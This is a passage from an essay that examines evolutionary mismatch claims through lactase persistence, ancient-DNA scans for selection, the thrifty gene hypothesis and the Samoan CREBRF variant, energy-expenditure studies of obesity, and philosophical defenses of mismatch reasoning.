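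They also admit that they originally paid too little attention to poverty, especially in cities, which makes any healthy diet hard to obtain. They cite a review of 68 studies, which found that the urban poor eat energy-dense food associated with obesity and also often go short of food. Paleo advice treats mismatch as something individuals correct by shopping differently. People who cannot afford fish and fresh vegetables live in the same mismatched environment, which will stay mismatched until somebody changes what food is sold near them and at what price.

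## Milk digestion and human evolution since farming began

The Paleolithic diet's ban on dairy depends on the claim that human genes have hardly changed since people began to farm. Evolutionary psychologists have made a similar claim about the mind. According to *Darwin in Mind*, a 2011 critique of their field, they reason that technology transformed human environments too quickly for genetic evolution to keep up in the few hundred generations since the Pleistocene. The book points out that this view took shape in the early 1980s, when biologists knew much less about the human genome.

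Milk is a good test of the claim because adults had no regular supply of it before people domesticated animals, and researchers can use ancient DNA to estimate when the ability to digest it spread.

### Lactase persistence

Milk contains a sugar called lactose. The small intestine can absorb it only after an enzyme, lactase, has split it into two simpler sugars. Babies make lactase, but most people, like other mammals, stop making much of it after weaning. If they then drink milk, the lactose reaches the colon undigested and bacteria ferment it, which often causes pain, bloating and diarrhea. About a third of people today keep making lactase as adults, a trait called lactase persistence. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that it evolved in several populations within the last 10,000 years.

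In Europeans the trait comes mainly from a change in a single letter of DNA, about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* explains that the new letter keeps the gene from shutting down after weaning, as it usually does, and that one copy from either parent is enough. Arab and African populations have four other variants in the same stretch of DNA. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, describe these as examples of gene-culture coevolution, in which a custom such as dairying changes which genes are advantageous.

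In Germany and Austria, 71 to 80 percent of people now carry at least one copy of the European variant. It was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe, according to *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009). The claim that human genes have not changed since the Stone Age is therefore wrong for at least this gene.

### Thousands of years of milk without the gene

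The usual explanation for the variant's spread was a feedback loop in which people who could digest milk were better nourished and had more children, and as the trait became more common, communities relied more on milk. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) tested this account against 6,899 traces of animal fat in broken pottery from 554 archaeological sites. Carbon isotopes distinguish milk fat from other animal fat, so the researchers could map where and when people used milk over 9,000 years.

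People used milk widely across Europe from the arrival of farming, with Greece as a puzzling exception. But in DNA from nearly 1,800 ancient people, the earliest carrier of the gene variant that lets adults digest milk lived around 4700 BC, and the variant did not become common until about 2000 BC. It also did not spread faster where people used more milk. A model in which selection varied with milk use fitted the DNA no better than one in which selection was the same everywhere.

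Data on living people also count against the nutritional account. Among about 333,000 British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, 92 percent of those without the trait mainly drank cow's milk, compared with 93 percent of those with it. The variant had no meaningful association with lifespan, number of children, vitamin D or bone density. In China, where few adults have the trait, milk consumption has increased more than 25-fold in five decades.

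The researchers propose that milk was dangerous to people without lactase persistence mainly when they were already starving or ill. After a failed harvest, people would have turned to fresh milk, which has more lactose than fermented products, and diarrhea that is a nuisance to a well-fed adult can kill a severely malnourished one. Infections, which probably became more common as people lived closer together and near animals, would also have made losing fluid more dangerous.

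Researchers tested the famine explanation by using swings in population size as a stand-in for hunger. The DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed those swings than if it was constant. For settlement density, their stand-in for infection, the figure was 284. These ratios compare each model only with constant selection, and the stand-ins are indirect, since populations also shrink for reasons other than hunger.

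Sunlight also predicted the spread of the variant better than constant selection did, which supports an older theory that milk supplied calcium to northern people who made little vitamin D. But sunlight varies with latitude, so the result may only reflect where the variant originated. The theory also cannot explain strong selection in Africa and the Middle East, where the climate is hot and milk may have been valuable as a fairly clean drink.

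Dairying does not always lead to lactase persistence. *Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders consume a lot of dairy but mostly lack the trait. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, reports that researchers are still trying to understand widespread milk drinking on the Mongolian steppe. Gut bacteria may help people there digest milk.

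If the famine and disease explanation is right, milk was dangerous to adults who lacked the enzyme to digest it mainly when they were also malnourished or ill. A British adult without the enzyme today drinks the same kind of milk as a Bronze Age villager did and comes to little harm. "Humans did not evolve to drink milk" is equally true of both, so neither could have used it to judge how dangerous milk was.

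### Searching the genome for steady trends

Lactase persistence could be a rare exception. To find out how many other variants selection had favored or opposed, Akbari, Perry and colleagues assembled DNA from 15,836 ancient people for *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026). These people lived in Europe and neighboring parts of Asia over a span of 18,000 years, and DNA from 10,016 of them had not been reported before. The researchers added 6,438 living people for comparison.

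The main difficulty is that a variant can become more common without being useful. Farmers from southwest Asia moved into Europe, and herders from the steppe followed them, each group bringing its own genes. Frequencies also drift by chance. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how closely each person was related to every other. They then asked, for each variant, whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction of its frequency beyond what their ancestry already predicted. In simplified form, the model is

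ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + s × t + g.

Here p is the variant's frequency in the population a person belonged to, t is time, a is a constant, and g is the part that ancestry accounts for. The left side is the log-odds of the frequency, which follows a straight line over time under constant selection. If s clearly differs from zero, the variant rose or fell steadily in a way that migration and chance do not explain.

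The test found 479 places in the genome where the probability that selection had acted was more than 99 percent, including the region around the lactase gene. Earlier scans of ancient DNA had found only 12 in 2015 and 21 in 2024. Of 38 earlier findings outside the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes, only 18 passed the new test. Most of the others seem to have resulted from population mixing rather than selection.

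Akbari and colleagues' method found twenty times as much selection as earlier methods, which might have meant it was too lenient, so they checked it against data not used in the test. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some trait in UK Biobank participants. This likelihood leveled off at about five times that of random variants, and the researchers set their threshold at that point. If many false findings had remained above the threshold, a stricter one should have raised the likelihood further. Computer simulations without directional selection did not produce this pattern.

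The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* also reports that directional selection accounts for only about 2 percent of changes in the frequency of gene variants. Most genetic change in the period was not adaptation, so a critic of mismatch cannot treat every difference between ancient and modern DNA as evidence that people have adjusted to farming.

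### What the variants were for

Researchers can find that selection favored a variant without knowing why. One example is a variant in an immune gene that is the major genetic risk factor for celiac disease, in which gluten from wheat and related grains damages the gut. People with two copies are about 19 times as susceptible to celiac disease or gluten sensitivity. Among Europeans, the variant rose from almost nothing to about 20 percent in the last 4,000 years, long after wheat farming began, although steady adaptation to bread should have made it rarer. Akbari and colleagues suspect that it protected people against some infection, but they cannot identify which.

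The celiac variant contradicts the claim that human genes have not changed since the Stone Age. It also complicates the opposing view, because the change made some people less suited to a farming diet. Evidence that humans have evolved since the Stone Age therefore does not show that grain is good for them. Showing that requires evidence about the specific food and gene.

The uncertainty is greater for traits that depend on many genes. For these, Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants as measured in people living now. They found steady trends in the scores for skin color, schizophrenia, household income, years of schooling and several traits related to obesity and diabetes, among others. Nobody in Bronze Age Europe had modern schooling, so selection favored something else that the same variants influenced. The Broad Institute warns against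 concluding that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier.

Another technical problem is that a score often relies on variants that are only near the ones that affect the trait. John Hawks points out in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that these patterns of neighboring variants differ between populations, including past ones. Akbari and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating some of the tests with effects measured in East Asians and within families. These checks make it less likely that the trends are artifacts of ancestry, but they do not show what the trait was 5,000 years ago.

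The results also come from a single part of the world. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues tested 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia, and Hawks reports that they identified 40 variants under selection. They had about an eighth as many genomes, so they would have found fewer variants even if selection had been just as common. Africa will be harder to study because DNA decays faster in hot climates.

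### An earlier argument that evolution sped up

Hawks, an anthropologist, had argued for rapid recent evolution nearly two decades earlier. In 2007 he and his collaborators found hundreds of variants that had arisen within the last 40,000 years and quickly become common in living people of European, African and East Asian ancestry. If selection had acted at that rate for 100,000 years, hundreds of new variants should by now have reached everyone and left long stretches of DNA around them with almost no variation. Such stretches are very rare, so the group concluded that selection had recently accelerated.

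They gave two reasons for this acceleration hypothesis. Migration, and later farming, had put people in new environments with new foods and diseases. Populations had also grown more than a hundredfold, and more people means more mutations, a few of them useful. Hawks compares this to buying more lottery tickets.

Hawks regards the ancient DNA as confirmation of his group's earlier estimate that selection had affected roughly one gene in seven. Akbari and colleagues project at least 3,800 cases of selection in total, most of them too weak to identify individually. Hawks calculates that this amounts to about one gene in six. The agreement is encouraging but rough, since the two estimates cover different periods and different kinds of selection.

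Of the two reasons, the new evidence also supports new environments better than a larger population. Akbari and colleagues estimate that at most a third of their variants are new mutations that have spread steadily since they arose. The rest were older variants that became useful or harmful when conditions changed. A larger population supplies more new mutations but isn't needed to explain why an old variant started to spread, while new environments could explain the spread of both new and old variants.

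Hawks's history also helps correct the comparison between 479 and 21, because the figure of 21 covers only ancient DNA. *A Map of Recent Positive Selection in the Human Genome*, a 2006 study of living people, had already reported more than 600 regions with signs of selection, by Hawks's count. Researchers had suspected for years that recent selection was common, and ancient DNA allowed them to observe the changes in gene frequencies.

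### How far selection gets in two centuries

The speed of selection matters more to mismatch than the number of variants. Suppose that the log-odds of a variant's frequency rise by s in every generation. The time needed to go from frequency p₁ to p₂ is then

generations = [ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))] / s.

If the selection coefficient s is 0.02, the log-odds of the variant's frequency rise by about 0.02 per generation. The log-odds are ln(1/99), or about −4.6, at a frequency of 1 percent and zero at 50 percent, so the variant needs 4.6 / 0.02, or about 230 generations, to rise from 1 to 50 percent. At 28 years per generation, that is about 6,400 years, well within the period since farming began.

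A favored variant that starts out more common, at 10 percent of the gene's copies in the population, would rise only to about 11.3 percent in seven generations, or about two centuries. Its odds start at 1 to 9, or 0.111, and seven generations multiply them by e^0.14, or 1.15, which gives 0.128.

The example's s of 0.02 is fast selection. The dairying study estimated selection on the lactase variant at 1.1 to 1.7 percent per generation across its whole area. Akbari and colleagues measure s over two generations, so 0.02 equals 4 percent on their scale, close to the maximum of 4.3 percent they found outside the HLA region. At their median of 0.86 percent, the variant would rise from 10 percent to about 10.3 percent in seven generations. To reach 50 percent in that time, its odds would have to grow by 37 percent every generation.

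Traits that depend on many genes also evolve slowly. Among the polygenic scores that Akbari and colleagues highlight, the score for skin color shifted the most, by 1.8 standard deviations in 10,000 years. At that pace, it would shift by less than 0.04 of a standard deviation in two centuries.

Recent evolution is therefore a much better objection to claims of mismatch with early farming than to claims about industrial life. Ten thousand years is about 360 generations, enough for a strongly favored gene variant to go from rare to nearly universal. Anyone who says that human bodies are unsuited to milk or grain has to show that the relevant genes did not change after farming began. Soft drinks and desk jobs are too recent for much genetic adaptation, and selection against diseases of later life is weak in any case. This does not show that soft drinks or desk jobs are harmful.

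### Adaptations that become mismatches

Supporters of the mismatch idea have a good reply to the evidence of recent evolution. Lea and colleagues cite recent adaptations to dairy farming and to malaria, the latter through a change in the DARC gene that spread in West Africa. They argue that fast local adaptation makes later mismatches possible, because a population closely adapted to one set of conditions can fare worse when those conditions change. Industrialization then transformed diets, activity and exposure to toxins in just a few generations.

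Akbari and colleagues' data include gene variants that went from useful to harmful. One variant of the gene TYK2 greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies. Its frequency rose from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, presumably because it had some other benefit, and has since fallen to about 3 percent. The researchers suggest that the common infections changed. If so, carriers were mismatched with their surroundings for a long time, for reasons that had little to do with the Stone Age.

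The reply preserves mismatch as an explanation, but such mismatches do not support advising everyone to live like a hunter-gatherer. The reference environment for the European lactase variant may be a farming village short of food 4,000 years ago, and the one for DARC may be a malarial part of West Africa.

The idea of mismatch also risks explaining too much. If genes can cause mismatch either because they haven't changed or because they adapted to conditions that are now gone, then neither finding can count against the idea. The three tests of Lea and colleagues guard against this, and lactase persistence in Britain today fails them. It could count as mismatched by Cofnas's definition, since the famines that may have favored it are gone, but the people who carry it are no worse off.

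## The thrifty gene as an explanation of obesity and diabetes

In 1962 the American geneticist James Neel argued that famine had spread genes that now cause type 2 diabetes. In this disease, blood sugar stays too high, largely because the body's tissues respond poorly to insulin, the hormone that signals them to take sugar in. The disease ran in families and was much more common in industrial countries than elsewhere. Neel proposed that some people had inherited a "thrifty genotype", which made them good at storing fat when food was plentiful and so helped them live through shortages. He argued that in industrial countries, where the shortages no longer come, the same genes make people ill.

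In *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses to understand variation* (2024), Brassington, Arner and colleagues counted 2,646 citations of Neel's paper by the end of 2023, four-fifths of them since 2002. They regard the modern idea of evolutionary mismatch as in many ways an expansion of the thrifty gene hypothesis. Researchers have had six decades to test Neel's hypothesis, so it is a good case for asking what would refute a claim of mismatch.

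### A mechanism that failed early

Neel thought that people with the thrifty genotype had a "quick insulin trigger". After a meal they would quickly release a lot of insulin, their tissues would take up the sugar, and less energy would go to waste. *Evolutionary origins of insulin resistance* points out that this works only if the tissues respond to the extra insulin. Within a few years researchers had found that in type 2 diabetes the tissues respond too little, a condition called insulin resistance.

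The hypothesis survived because its supporters substituted insulin resistance for the quick insulin release that Neel had proposed. *The sedentary (r)evolution* describes a version in which starving people's muscles become resistant to insulin and burn fat, leaving sugar for the brain. The review attributes this version to Neel himself.

Neel also revised the hypothesis. In 1962 doctors did not clearly distinguish type 2 diabetes from type 1, and Neel's paper treated them as one disease with a simple genetic cause. He later said the hypothesis applied to type 2 diabetes, and also to obesity, high blood pressure and the cluster of related problems called metabolic syndrome. He acknowledged that the genetics were much more complicated than he had assumed.

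### What the hypothesis predicts

Brassington and colleagues list four predictions:

1. Some people carry genetic variants that make them prone to these diseases in modern conditions.
2. The diseases are more common in industrial populations than in subsistence-level ones.
3. The variants that raise the risk show signs of past selection.
4. The same variants are beneficial where food is limited.

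Evidence strongly supports the first two predictions. Geneticists have linked hundreds of places in the genome to body fat, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease, and all of these conditions are rare among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. But both predictions would also hold if Neel were wrong. Genes affect a smoker's risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer is rare where nobody smokes, but this doesn't show that selection once favored genes for lung cancer. Only the third and fourth predictions distinguish Neel's hypothesis from the observation that genes and environment both matter.

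There is little evidence on the fourth. Brassington and colleagues mention the APOE4 variant, which raises the risk of heart disease and neurological disease in industrial populations. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, the variant is associated with less inflammation and no increase in heart disease. APOE4 is a good candidate for a mismatch, but the Tsimane also live with many infections, so the benefit may have little to do with saving energy. According to Brassington and colleagues, nobody has systematically compared the effects of such variants where food is limited and where it is abundant.

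### Famine and the drifty gene

John Speakman, a biologist who studies how animals and people use energy, became the best-known critic of the hypothesis. Many of the objections concern famine. Famine favors fat storage only if it regularly kills thin people more often than fat ones.

Comparisons of hunter-gatherer societies have not found regular famines. These societies eat many different foods, move when one runs short and usually share what they have. Brassington and colleagues point out that sharing would also make survival depend less on each person's reserves, since the group would starve or recover together. Some researchers have therefore suggested that selection for thrift began only with farming, when people depended on harvests that could fail. Speakman's review found the links between famine, body fat and death much more complicated than the hypothesis implies. *The Microbiota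 and Evolution of Obesity* notes that infectious disease and diarrhea are significant causes of death in famines, so a strong immune system might have been more useful than body fat.

Speakman also doubted that being overweight could have been so beneficial in the past. If it had been, selection would have made the genes for it nearly universal by now. But many people stay thin even where food is cheap and always available.

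His alternative is the "drifty gene" hypothesis. *Gene-nutrient interactions and susceptibility to human obesity* explains that being too fat was dangerous for human ancestors who had to escape predators, so selection kept an upper limit on body weight. Fire and better weapons then made predators much less of a threat. Selection no longer maintained the limit, and variants that raised it became more common or rarer by chance, a process called genetic drift. Chance would have given people different limits, which would explain why some people in rich countries become obese and others don't.

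Thrifty and drifty genes would have much the same effects today but different histories. Geneticists can look for the traces that selection leaves in DNA and drift usually does not. Brassington and colleagues consider the drifty gene hypothesis neither well tested nor well supported, so evidence against thrifty genes does not by itself support it.

### Searching for signs of selection

In 2009, Southam and colleagues tested all 30 gene variants then known to affect type 2 diabetes or obesity. They did not find that selection had favored these variants more often than chance would predict. Byars and colleagues did find such a pattern for heart disease, but Neel's hypothesis was about diabetes.

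Reviews disagree about what Speakman's group found. *The Microbiota and Evolution of Obesity* reports that Wang and Speakman examined 115 variants linked to obesity and found no evidence of selection. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* credits the group with finding nine variants that selection had favored. Four of them promote fat storage and five promote leanness, about the split expected by chance. Either result weakens the hypothesis. Three of the four fat-storing variants also showed selection from more than 30,000 years ago, long before farming. That is hard to reconcile with the version of the hypothesis that places the famines in the farming era because hunter-gatherers seemed to have had too few of them.

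These searches are inconclusive because weak selection on each of the hundreds of variants involved would be hard to detect. Brassington and colleagues add that many studies use risk variants identified in Europeans but look for signs of selection in other populations, so the two may not match.

Supporters also have some positive results. *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective* describes a 2020 study in *Cell* as the first proof of a thrifty gene. The study concerned 2q21.3, a region of chromosome 2 that also contains the lactase gene, so selection for digesting milk is an obvious rival explanation for any sign of selection there.

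### The Samoan variant

The strongest candidate for a thrifty gene comes from Samoa, which has one of the world's highest rates of obesity. *A thrifty variant in CREBRF strongly influences body mass index in Samoans* (Minster, Hawley and colleagues, 2016) reports a variant of the gene CREBRF that is common in Samoa and extremely rare in most other places. The researchers found it by searching the genomes of 3,072 Samoans and confirmed the result in 2,102 others. Each copy is associated with an increase of 1.36 to 1.45 in body mass index, or about four kilograms for someone 1.70 meters tall. No other common variant known at the time had nearly as large an effect. The variant also showed signs of past selection, and fat cells engineered to overproduce the altered protein in the laboratory used less energy and stored more fat.

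The CREBRF variant is the best example of a thrifty gene. It looks like what Neel predicted, except that it seems to protect against diabetes, the disease he proposed thrifty genes to explain. Loos (2016), in *CREBRF variant increases obesity risk and protects against diabetes in Samoans*, notes that the variant is associated with a 1.3-fold higher risk of obesity and a 1.6-fold lower risk of type 2 diabetes.

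Later research has also raised doubts about whether the variant promotes fat storage in people. *The impact of CREBRF rs373863828 Pacific-variant on infant body composition* reports that infants of Polynesian ancestry with the variant had about 0.4 kilograms less body fat at 12 to 18 months than infants without it, at a similar BMI. Studies of adults suggest that the variant raises BMI mainly by adding lean tissue such as muscle. *A murine model of the human CREBRFR457Q obesity-risk variant* reports that mice with an equivalent mutation showed no change in how they handled energy or sugar under nutritional stress. Carriers do release more insulin in response to sugar, which resembles Neel's quick insulin trigger, but they have lower rates of diabetes, whereas his hypothesis predicts higher rates.

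Supporters of the thrifty gene suggest that the CREBRF variant spread as the ancestors of Polynesians sailed long distances to settle remote islands. People who stored energy well might have been more likely to survive the voyages and the first hungry years on land. *Polygenic and single-locus selection on BMI during Polynesian expansion* (Miwa, Isshiki et al., 2025) tested this with the genomes of 22 Tongan men. A variant that spreads quickly carries a long stretch of neighboring DNA with it, because there has been little time for that stretch to break up. The stretch around the CREBRF variant was exceptionally long. Miwa and colleagues estimate that the variant started to become more common about 2,800 years (100 generations) ago, around the time that people settled Tonga.

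The timing fits, but selection may not fully explain how common the variant is. Miwa and colleagues estimate a selection coefficient of 0.013, which over 100 generations would multiply a variant's odds by e^1.3, or about 3.7. That would raise its frequency from roughly 9 percent to the 26 percent found in Samoa. If it started out rarer, something else must have contributed. *Fetal Growth Restriction and Its Metabolism-Related Long-Term Outcomes* mentions an alternative explanation for Samoans' genetic susceptibility to obesity, which is that small groups founded the island populations. A variant that happened to be common among the founders would be common among their descendants, whether or not it was useful.

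Miwa and colleagues also estimated how the combined effect of about 1,000 other variants on BMI had changed. This effect rose between about 100 and 50 generations ago and then fell, and a separate test indicated recent selection for lower BMI. They suggest that the reversal may reflect European contact and modernization, but by their own dates the decline began 50 generations, or 1,400 years, ago, about a thousand years before Europeans first reached Tonga in the 17th century. The estimates are also rough, because the sample was small and the variants' effects were taken from studies of East Asians. The combined score improved predictions of BMI among the ten men under 45, but not among all 22.

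Even if CREBRF is a thrifty gene, it explains little of the obesity in Samoa. *Exploring the Paradoxical Relationship of a Creb 3 Regulatory Factor Missense Variant* reports that 41.2 percent of Samoan men and 65.1 percent of women were obese in 2013, using a higher BMI threshold meant for Polynesians. The variant makes up 25.9 percent of copies of the gene, so the average Samoan has about 0.52 copies (2 × 0.259). At 1.4 BMI points per copy, the variant adds about 0.7 points to the average BMI. Brown University (2016), which announced the discovery, describes the islands' obesity as recent and heavily influenced by processed food and less active lives. Medical Xpress' *Newly found, 'thrifty' genetic variant influences Samoan obesity* (2016) reported that Stephen McGarvey, who helped lead the research, warned people not to conclude that Samoans are "fated to be obese".

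### How much energy people use

Obesity could result from mismatch even if no gene for thrift exists. Human appetites may suit a world in which food was less fattening, or bodies may need more exercise than office workers get. Health agencies usually blame both diet and inactivity. It is hard to tell how much each contributes because dietary surveys are unreliable and people who move more do not necessarily burn more energy over the day.

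In *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025) instead compiled measurements of energy use for 4,213 adults aged 18 to 60 from 34 populations, ranging from Hadza hunter-gatherers to Norwegians. Speakman is one of the many coauthors.

The measurements came from the doubly labeled water method. Volunteers drink water that contains rare, harmless forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and exhaled carbon dioxide. Over one or two weeks, the difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide a person produced, and therefore how much energy they burned. The same test gives an estimate of body fat.

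McGrosky and colleagues then estimated the energy that went into physical activity as

activity = 0.9 × total − basal.

Basal expenditure is the energy the body uses at rest, and the factor of 0.9 allows for the roughly 10% of energy used to digest food. Someone who burns 10 megajoules a day in total and 6 at rest therefore uses about 3 on activity.

People in richer countries burned more energy in total because they were bigger. After adjustment for body size, total expenditure was about 6 percent lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed. Most of this difference came from basal expenditure, which was 11 percent lower, possibly because people who have fewer infections spend less energy on their immune systems. Activity expenditure did not differ significantly. The Hadza are far more active than Americans, but they burned about as much energy per day for their size.

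The differences in energy expenditure were much too small to account for the differences in body fat. Men in the most developed countries had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than Hadza men. But a difference in size-adjusted expenditure as large as the one between economic groups was associated with a difference of less than one percentage point in body fat among men, and no clear difference among women. McGrosky and colleagues conclude that lower expenditure explains at most about a tenth of the extra body fat that comes with economic development.

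This is strong evidence against the idea that people in rich countries are fatter mainly because they sit still and burn fewer calories. It does not contradict the evidence that exercise protects the heart, since exercise can improve the arteries without making anyone thinner. McGrosky and colleagues say that public health agencies should promote both diet and exercise.

A dietary mismatch is still possible, and the study offers some support for one. Participants' weight was stable, so they must have absorbed about as much energy as they burned, and people in richer countries absorbed more than people in poorer ones. In the 25 populations with data on diet, people had more body fat where more of their calories came from ultraprocessed food, meaning industrial formulations of five or more ingredients. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, energy expenditure and economic development.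 Meat consumption was not associated with body fat once they accounted for ultraprocessed food.

But McGrosky and colleagues attribute the nine-tenths that expenditure leaves unexplained to food without having measured most people's diets. The study also observed each population at a single time, so it cannot establish causes. They raise the possibility that exercise helps to regulate hunger, in which case inactivity might lead people to eat too much instead of burning too little. Testing this would require different evidence, such as experiments that change people's activity and measure how much they eat.

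### How to rescue a mismatch claim from any result

The inactivity explanation was specific enough for measurements to count against it. The thrifty gene hypothesis is harder to refute because its defenders have been able to change the proposed date, environment and trait.

Neel proposed that famines among hunter-gatherers selected for the thrifty gene. After studies suggested that hunter-gatherers seldom starved, other researchers proposed that the selection happened after farming began. In the Pacific version, it happened on voyages within the last 3,500 years or so.

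Brassington and colleagues argue that Neel paid too much attention to famine. Compared with other great apes, humans have large brains, long lives and many children, all of which take a lot of energy. Food could therefore have been limited enough to favor fat storage without frequent famines. This is plausible, and it would explain why humans are fatter than other primates. But it applies to the whole species, so it doesn't by itself explain why some populations have more diabetes than others, which Neel also wanted to explain.

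The trait has changed even more. Insulin resistance replaced the quick insulin trigger, and the hypothesis came to cover obesity as well as diabetes. If the CREBRF variant mainly adds muscle, supporters of the hypothesis can say that muscle was useful for paddling a canoe or keeping warm at sea. Miwa and colleagues mention both possibilities. Either might be true, but neither is thrift, because a muscular sailor would need more food. McGrosky and colleagues found that people with more lean tissue use more energy.

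The claim "This variant spread in Tonga 2,800 years ago because carriers stored more fat and survived food shortages" has several parts, any of which could turn out to be false. No one study can refute the vaguer claim that "some trait that was once useful somewhere now causes obesity", because there is always another trait, place or period to try. People who defend the vaguer claim with evidence for the specific one are claiming more certainty than they have. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* calls the thrifty gene hypothesis "a crucial concept" after acknowledging that critics fault it for lacking direct genetic evidence.

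Revising a hypothesis is reasonable if the new version rules out some outcomes. The voyaging hypothesis predicts that the variant spread when people settled the islands, that its carriers store more fat, and that they cope better when food is short. If its supporters accept these predictions as tests, evidence could refute the hypothesis. The timing fits, the evidence on fat is mostly unfavorable, and the studies described here do not measure how carriers cope with a shortage.

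### Lloyd's reply: test the parts

In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) think critics of mismatch explanations are too pessimistic. Skeptics often call mismatch claims "just-so stories". Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is only an untested hypothesis, and every hypothesis starts out untested. Evidence about the past can be hard to find, but geologists and other historical scientists have the same problem.

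Like Lea and colleagues in their three tests, they want evidence of harm in the new environment and of the mechanism behind it. They also want researchers to name the population and show that the trait is heritable, existed in the ancestral environment, and was useful or at least harmless there. Researchers can test each part separately. The ancestral environment may be distant or fairly recent. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms have them too, while some features of digestion may date from the first farms.

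Their best example involves aquatic insects that mistake solar panels for ponds. The insects find water by looking for polarized light, which solar panels reflect even more strongly than water does, and many of them lay their eggs on the glass. Horváth and colleagues measured the reflections and let insects choose between surfaces. They then added white borders, which made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. A wrong account of what attracted the insects would probably not have led to a remedy that worked so well.

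Lloyd and colleagues say that confirmation is a matter of degree, and that each well-supported part of a claim makes it stronger. This is a good answer to the charge that mismatch claims are untestable in principle, but it gives less support to the thrifty gene hypothesis. The CREBRF variant is heritable and seems to have spread when the hypothesis predicts, but there is no direct evidence that it helped anyone through a famine, how it works in the body is disputed, and it has a benefit as well as a harm. Lloyd and colleagues say less about how many parts of a claim have to fail before researchers should give it up.

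Their definition also makes the general idea harder to refute. A trait that was neutral or even harmful in the past still counts as mismatched if it does new harm in a new environment. By that standard, obesity is a mismatch whether Neel's thrifty genes or Speakman's drifty genes explain it, even though the two hypotheses disagree about how the genes became common. Cofnas's stricter definition requires that the trait spread in the past because of what it did.

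### Morris's reply: use it to search

The philosopher Rick Morris defends mismatch differently in *Be fruitful and multiply* (2019), beginning with the gap between health and reproductive fitness. Nearsightedness makes life harder, but in a country with opticians it may not reduce how many children people have. If a disease has no effect on reproduction, it is unclear in what sense the patient is badly adapted.

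Morris therefore proposes to treat mismatch as a heuristic for deciding where to look first for a disease's cause. Suppose a disease is rare among hunter-gatherers. It has also quickly become more common, so its cause is probably in the environment, but there are too many possible causes to check them all. A researcher who follows the heuristic first tests the features of modern life that are new in evolutionary terms, using standard epidemiological methods. If one of them turns out to cause the disease, that finding holds even if the evolutionary story that suggested it is false.

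The history of obesity research partly supports this. Inactivity and ultraprocessed food are both new, so both would have been on the heuristic's list of possible causes. Without having to settle whether thrifty genes exist, researchers have since measured energy use and found evidence against inactivity as a main cause of obesity, which leaves ultraprocessed food as a leading candidate.

Morris admits that the heuristic can mislead researchers. They may accept an evolutionary story because it sounds plausible, without testing the proposed cause. They may also focus on something new but harmless and overlook the real cause. He still takes the research that followed Neel's paper as evidence that the heuristic is useful. That is weak evidence, because a hypothesis can keep researchers busy for decades without producing a treatment.

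Morris's defense may also fail to satisfy people who use mismatch to explain disease, because a rule for searching can be useful without explaining anything. Someone who adopts mismatch as such a rule cannot then say that people are obese *because* they evolved to survive famines.

### Genes, land and food

Critics of the thrifty gene also object to what it led people to ignore. Neel called for studies of "primitive" hunter-gatherers and wrote of the "blessings of civilization". Brassington and colleagues, who want to keep the core of the idea, say that Neel's 1962 paper treats the change in these people's lives as neutral or even good, and does not acknowledge colonization, forced assimilation, racism or poverty. They cite critics who argue that the search for genetic explanations of disease in Indigenous peoples encouraged genetic determinism, the belief that genes alone determine what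 happens to people. One of them, McDermott, called biological determinism a "health hazard" in the title of a 1998 article.

*Gene-Diet Interactions in Childhood Obesity* describes the Pima people of Arizona as the best-studied example of a group with thrifty genes, whose bodies store fat for "a famine that never arrived". The Pima irrigated their fields from the Gila River until settlers upstream diverted the water in the 19th century. An account that goes straight from ancient famines to modern abundance leaves out how the Pima lost the means to grow their own food, and it lets people avoid discussing water rights.

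Defenders can fairly reply that Neel never blamed genes alone. In the title of his paper, he attributed the thrifty genotype's harm to "progress", a word he put in quotation marks. A mismatch explanation always involves both a body and an environment, but later readers often focused on the body. Brassington and colleagues argue that better genetics counters stereotypes by replacing vague claims about whole peoples with evidence about particular variants. Most genetic research has involved people of European ancestry, and avoiding research on Indigenous groups would leave those groups with less useful medicine. The discovery of the CREBRF variant supports this argument, since geneticists could hardly have found the variant without studying Pacific Islanders.

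Brassington and colleagues try to avoid Neel's mistake in their research with the Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia. Over the last 50 years, government pressure to assimilate, the clearing of forests, and new roads and buildings have transformed many of their villages. The project has worked with more than 600 people in ten villages. The share of people who had recently eaten wild meat ranged from almost nobody in some villages to nearly everyone in others. Women's average body fat ranged from 18 to 34 percent by village and was higher closer to the capital, Kuala Lumpur. People of similar ancestry live in both kinds of village, and the researchers are sequencing genomes to find out whether variants that were once useful now cause harm. Whatever they find, these changes happened within one or two generations, too quickly for new genes to be the cause, and they included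 identifiable decisions by governments and companies.

People in companies also design ultraprocessed foods and decide what goes into them. McGrosky and colleagues suggest that the taste, energy density and appearance of these foods may disrupt the body's fullness signals, and that low prices and long shelf lives make extra calories easy to get. They do not accuse companies of trying to make people fat, and they note that the modern food system has also made affordable food available almost everywhere and helped people grow taller. But they call for regulation of "food environments", which would make little sense if the present one were simply a fact of nature.

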